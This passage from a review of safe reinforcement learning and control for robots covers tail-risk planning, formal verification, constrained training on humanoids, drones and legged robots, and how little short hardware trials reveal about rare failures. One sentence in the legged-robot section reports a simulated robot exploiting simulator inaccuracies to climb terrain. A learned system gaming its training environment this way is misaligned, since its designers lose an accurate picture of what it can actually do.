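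Neither percentage estimates how often the truck would crash on the road. The stress tester tended to repeat one pattern of failure. The second method's failures were more varied and involved more likely noise. Warner and colleagues attribute five of the second method's nine collisions to the planner and judge the other four physically unavoidable. They assumed a bell curve for the sensor noise instead of measuring a real sensor, and intended the curve as an upper limit on the error of an acceptable sensor.

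### Guarantees for planning with a tail limit

Some methods check the tail while the robot is choosing its actions. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many possible continuations before each decision and explores the promising ones further. Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, add a CVaR limit, enforced by a multiplier. Their theorem covers a search whose measured CVaR is within the limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true CVaR exceeds the limit by at most ε, provided that the search has visited each decision point at least N times. For a single cost of at most 1 per step,

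$$N \ge \frac{4\ln(2/\delta)}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2}$$

With δ = 5%, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1, this is about 148,000 visits to each decision point. With α = 0.01 it is about 15 million, far more than a robot could simulate between two decisions.

The planner did well in tests with much less searching than that. In a simulated highway task with costs scaled from 0 to 1, the average cost of the worst 10% of outcomes was 0.70 for ordinary tree search and 0.30 with the CVaR limit. A second version, which adds a safety margin for errors in the planner's model, reduced it to 0.24. The margin shrinks with more visits, but the designer must choose its initial size, for example by comparing simulated trips with real ones.

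### Proof instead of trials

Formal verification avoids counting failures by proving that no trajectory of a model violates the specification. Like a shield's guarantee, the proof covers every event in the model, however rare, but doesn't cover events the model leaves out.

In an example from Dietrich and colleagues, one car follows another. They took the starting conditions from which the rear car can avoid a collision if it brakes at 8 m/s², then simulated it braking at only 3 m/s². About 0.85% of these supposedly safe starting conditions led to a collision.

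Engineers can sometimes test a model's assumptions in fewer trials than they would need to estimate the accident rate by counting accidents. Every stop gives a measurement of braking strength, whereas a trip without a collision gives only one yes-or-no result. But Liu and Feng warn that assumptions about rare events are difficult to verify. If a robot meets oil on the floor on one trip in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 trips for a 95% chance of observing the oil's effect on braking at least once.

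## What has been shown on robots?

Most results for all three kinds of specification come from simulators. Several groups have also tested controllers that use these specifications on physical robots, mainly small drones and four-legged robots, usually in ten runs or fewer.

### A probability limit on a humanoid and a drone

Mestres and colleagues deployed policies trained under a safety limit on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. Their method, RSGF-RL (for "robust safe gradient flow"), corrects each training update before applying it. It first computes the direction in which ordinary PPO would change the network's weights. It then picks the closest direction ξ that satisfies

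$$\alpha V + \nabla V^{\top}\xi + \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert\xi\rVert^2 \le 0$$

V is the estimated expected cost minus the budget, so it is negative when the policy is within the limit. The second term predicts how fast the cost will rise in direction ξ, and the third allows for error in that prediction. If V is zero, the predicted cost must not rise. If V is negative, the update may use only a small part of the spare budget, at most 1.5% in the drone experiment. A control barrier function limits a robot's actions in much the same way. If no direction satisfies the condition, the update only reduces cost.

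With exact estimates and small enough steps, a policy that starts within the limit stays within it throughout training. Lagrangian methods lack this property.

| Task | Condition for safety | Target for unsafe ten-second episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | Base at least 0.67 m high, roll within 20°, pitch within 29°, centre of pressure inside the area its feet support | 10% |
| Humanoid squatting | Base at least 0.4 m high | 10% |
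| Humanoid crawling | Base and head at most 0.2 m high | 10% |
| Drone flight | At least 0.1 m from obstacles and the arena's edge | 5% |

These targets are lenient. If episodes are independent, a humanoid that exactly meets the 10% target has a 53% chance of operating for a minute without a violation.

In simulation, with five training runs per method, RSGF-RL had far fewer violations than ordinary PPO on the walking task and eventually reached a comparable reward. On squatting, it was safer than PPO-Lagrangian with very similar performance, and it was safer and performed better than CPO. PPO with a well-chosen penalty did about as well as RSGF-RL, but the right penalty varied widely between tasks. For the drone, larger penalties made PPO's training unstable.

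The policies then ran on the physical robots without further training. The humanoid performed its whole-body skills, and the drone avoided obstacles while staying inside the arena. These trials show that the policies transfer to hardware. Mestres and colleagues describe them as successful but give no number of runs or violation rate for them, so the failure rate on hardware is unknown.

### Where the theory stops

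Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet some of the theorems' conditions, including those on step size and on the number of episodes per update. The number of episodes falls far short. The squatting policy has more than 160,000 weights and trained for about 6,000 updates. For the guarantee to hold over all the updates with about 94% probability, the theorem would require some 800 million episodes per update, assuming that each component of an episode's gradient estimate is at most 1 and the tolerance for estimation error is 0.1. Each update in the experiment used 24 steps from each of 4,096 simulated robots, and the whole training run had about 590 million steps.

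The discount factor also loosens the limit on unsafe episodes. With the humanoid's settings (500-step episodes and γ = 0.99), the training cost caps the rate of unsafe episodes at only about 30 times the target. For a 10% target, the cap is about 300%, which has no effect because the rate can't exceed 100%. The drone makes 100 decisions a second, so its episodes have twice as many steps and its cap is even higher.

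The cost and reward estimates are also biased by an unknown amount, and the analysis does not directly cover the tightening of the crawling height limit from 0.3 m to 0.2 m during training. The theorems therefore do not explain the low violation rates in simulation, which are experimental results.

### Constraints on legged robots

Constraints can also keep a policy from exploiting errors in its simulator. *LoComposition* (2026) trains a four-legged robot to cross rough ground with little energy while staying within its hardware's operating limits. Without those limits, the simulated robot learned to climb difficult terrain by exploiting inaccuracies in the simulator. Adding the limits as constraints reduced violations by more than 99% and worked much better than putting them in the reward. The final policy crossed several kinds of obstacle on a physical Unitree Go2 without retraining. The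 smallest obstacle was about 30% as high as the robot's body.

*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) limits jerky motion with constraints at every step, grouped separately for the upper and lower body. A physical G1 humanoid running the resulting policy walked across varied terrain. The paper describes constrained training for humanoid hardware as an open challenge, because most methods have been tested only in simulation.

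Some constraints can be adjusted after training. In *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025), a learned policy for a six-legged robot sends its commands to a lower-level controller that solves an optimisation problem with hard and soft constraints. Changing those constraints during deployment helped fine-tune the policy and sped up its transfer from the simulator.

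All three projects constrain how the robot moves. Respecting a joint limit or walking smoothly protects the machine and may prevent falls, but none of these constraints covers people near the robot.

### Constraints on vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), the SafeVLA method treats training such models as a CMDP, with a separate limit for each kind of harm. It also provokes unsafe behaviour so that training includes examples of it.

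*SafeDojo* (2026) also sets an expected-cost limit, but trains the policy on trajectories generated by a learned world model, which avoids risky trials on a real robot. However, accidents that the world model fails to predict don't count toward the limit.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) replaces the expected-cost limit with a learned safety value. Training maximises reward where this value indicates that the robot can stay safe, and teaches the robot to recover when it is near unsafe states. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, the method reduced cumulative safety cost by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 0.13 compared with SafeVLA.

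This is encouraging because Tetteh and Fleming's feasibility gating used the same division and failed on their navigation tasks. But ShieldVLA also has a new source of safety labels, a vision-language model that scores scenes against a written rubric, and the improvement may come partly from these labels. The improvement is also in average cost, which does not show whether the worst episodes became less harmful.

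### A drone in changing wind

*From Space to Time* (Tonkens, Yip and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of how much worst-case caution limits a robot. It studies a drone flying between buildings, where the wind strengthens as the drone descends. A safety filter designed for the strongest possible wind everywhere may never let the drone leave its starting area, while one that assumes the current wind will continue can let it descend too far to recover.

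SPACE2TIME treats wind that varies from place to place as wind that grows over time. The filter takes the latest wind measurement, assumes that the wind will keep growing at the highest recently measured rate, and requires that the drone can still return to a safe region above the buildings. A comparison with other filters used 50 simulated flights per filter, with ten goals per flight and randomised wind.

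| Assumption about wind | How the safety value was computed | Flights with a violation | Average closest distance to goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest wind everywhere | On a grid | 0% | 1.95 |
| Current wind continues | On a grid | 96% | 1.09 |
| Wind keeps growing (SPACE2TIME) | On a grid | 2% | 0.78 |
| Current wind continues | Neural network | 90% | 1.19 |
| Wind keeps growing (SPACE2TIME) | Neural network | 34% | 1.02 |

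The worst-case filter had no safety violations but stayed far from its goals. When the safety value came from a grid, SPACE2TIME got much closer to the goals, and only one flight in 50 failed. When the value came from a neural network, a third of the flights failed, mostly because of errors in the learned value. Many of these failures happened outside the windy areas.

In the hardware experiment, a Crazyflie drone flew among stacked boxes while Tonkens and colleagues simulated wind by adding false disturbances to its measured position and motion. The experiment had to use a neural network because the more realistic drone model has too many dimensions for a grid. The drone stayed safe in all five trials with SPACE2TIME but crashed in four of five with the filter that assumed constant wind.

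If the two filters were equally safe, there would be only about a 2% chance that all four crashes happened with the second one, so SPACE2TIME is probably safer. Its absolute failure rate is much less certain, because a filter that fails on 34% of flights, as the neural version did in simulation, would still complete five trials without a failure about one time in eight.

### Four-legged robots under disturbance

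Oh and colleagues tested their barrier filter on a four-legged robot only in simulation. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) applies a barrier filter to a physical Go2 that has to jump a 25 cm gap. The filter's safety margin combines the body's height and tilt with contact forces on parts other than the feet. With a filter that only avoids failure, the robot rarely completes the jump because it can stay on its side of the gap. A filter that requires a safe crossing often gets the robot across but lets it fall on landing. The paper's filter also requires the robot to remain safe after crossing.

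The simulation test ran 1,000 episodes for each filter while an adversary pushed the robot's body with up to 30 newtons of force. The new filter succeeded significantly more often than the other two. On hardware, the filtered robot crossed the gap, landed and stayed upright, but this was a demonstration and did not measure reliability.

Other trials used less controlled disturbances. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) reports ten hardware trials of a reachability-based planner on a four-legged robot, with loose, slippery ground and people who pushed the robot or tried to stop it. The paper's safety score is the share of trials without a collision among those that reached the goal, so a collision on a trial that never reached the goal does not lower it. In a study before the hardware trials, the robot occasionally collided when the injected disturbance was near the assumed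 bound of 0.5 m/s. Such a disturbance and errors in the planner's model could together exceed the bound.

In *LEAP-CBF* (2026), a physical Go2 robot had to pass four waypoints while avoiding a drone that kept turning towards it at random. The training model assumed the drone would fly straight at constant speed. When the drone turned into the robot's path, a standard reachability filter let the two collide, while the paper's own filter prevented a collision.

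Engineers can also measure disturbances and limit the probability of failure. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) tested this on a Go2 crossing a sideways-sloping ramp covered in slippery plates. The researchers collected 5,000 steps of data on how the course pushed the robot off its path. The robot consistently slid out of the safe area without a filter or with one that assumed no disturbance. With the probabilistic filter, four of five runs succeeded. The data came from the same ramp as the test, so the trial does not show how the filter would handle another surface.

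### Swerving around an obstacle

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a safety value with an expected-cost limit. Five professional drivers made more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres in a production car. From these data, a network learned to predict whether the car could still avoid both hitting the obstacle and losing stability. Each step has zero cost if the network predicts that the car can avoid both, and a cost of up to 1 otherwise. The discounted total may average at most 1.0, so the specification would allow one step at maximum cost on every trip.

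In simulation, three versions of the method avoided every collision across ten random seeds. The full method also always brought the car to its target beyond the obstacle without leaving the road or turning too far. The average success rate fell to 90% with a simpler multiplier update, and to 70% when the cost depended only on the current margin. Looking ahead therefore helped the car recover after the swerve, but the test could not show whether it prevented collisions.

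Jiang and colleagues report a single comparison between a learned policy and a conventional planner, with one stationary obstacle on a test track that had about a third of the grip of dry asphalt. The car approached the obstacle at 15 m/s with its electronic stability control switched off. Stopping from that speed would take about 38 m. Both methods avoided the obstacle, but the learned policy did so more smoothly. Its peak sideways speed was 0.67 m/s, compared with 1.24 m/s for the planner, and its largest steering angle was 5°, compared with 11°.

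### Steering a foundation model with a formula

The largest temporal-logic test on general-purpose robot models, reported in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026), took place entirely in simulation. The method enforces an STL formula without retraining the model. At each step, the model gives a probability to each possible action, such as moving 0.2 m forward or turning by 30°. For each action, the method predicts what would happen if the robot took it and then followed a backup policy trained to satisfy the formula. It removes every action after which the backup policy would fail, then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. For example, if the model gives 70% to moving forward, 20% to turning left and 10% to turning right, but moving forward would make the robot miss a deadline, the probabilities for left and right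 become 67% and 33%.

In the main test, a simulated household robot had to find a laptop under the formula

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,180]}R_1 \wedge \mathbf{F}_{[0,180]}R_2 \wedge \mathbf{F}_{[0,180]}R_3 \wedge \mathbf{G}_{[0,180]}\neg\text{forbidden}$$

The formula requires the robot to visit three regions within 180 steps, in any order, while avoiding the forbidden areas. Yüksel and Aksaray tested three foundation models with each of two backup policies, one trained with TGPO and one with a reward based on a time-varying "funnel". They ran each combination 200 times. All 1,200 runs satisfied the formula, whereas the unmodified models never did, because they weren't given the formula. The table shows how often the robot found the laptop.

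| Foundation model | No formula enforced | Funnel backup | TGPO backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| PoliFormer | 100% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| FLaRe | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

The loss depends on the backup policy because the method rejects any action after which that policy would fail, even if another policy could succeed. SPOC, which learned only by imitating demonstrations, lost the most. Models trained this way tend to struggle in situations that the demonstrations did not cover.

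The perfect satisfaction rate follows from the assumptions. Yüksel and Aksaray prove that the robot always satisfies the formula if its motion model is exact and the backup policy can satisfy the formula from the start, and the simulation met both conditions. The simulated house was also static, with a known floor plan, so these runs are little evidence of how the method would work when a robot's wheels slip or a person blocks its path.

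Manganaris and colleagues used automata-constrained learning to train a UR5e robot arm to visit three points in order inside a cabinet without touching the cabinet wall or the table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs. They then deployed it on the physical arm, but they do not report how many times they ran it there. The simulated cabinet matched the real one exactly, and the policy chose its actions from the simulator's state. The deployment therefore showed that the arm could carry out the planned motions safely, but did not test whether it could detect a misplaced obstacle.

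### Could these trials reveal a rare catastrophe?

None of these trials was long enough to show that a catastrophe is rare. The table gives the highest failure rate compatible with each result at 95% confidence, assuming the runs are independent.

| Controller | Setting | Runs | Failures | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE2TIME drone | Hardware | 5 | 0 | 45% |
| Probabilistic filter on a ramp | Hardware | 5 | 1 | 66% |
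| Automata-constrained arm | Simulation | 16 | 0 | 17% |
| Oh and colleagues' barrier filter | Simulation | 50 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Each steered foundation model | Simulation | 200 | 0 | 1.5% |

Policy C, which hits a person on 1% of trips, would have a 95% chance of completing five runs without hitting anyone, and even 200 such runs would not rule out a 1% rate. The barrier filter faced an adversary in all 50 of its runs, so its figure does not apply to normal use.

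None of these studies compares an expected-cost limit, a worst-case criterion and a temporal-logic formula on the same task. ShieldVLA's comparison with SafeVLA covers the first two, but the methods also differ in their safety labels. Manganaris and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the specification. When they replaced the smallest safety margin with a total cost, their method almost always failed. That test was in simulation and changed only how one algorithm learned to avoid violations, so it does not show that expected-cost limits work worse in general.
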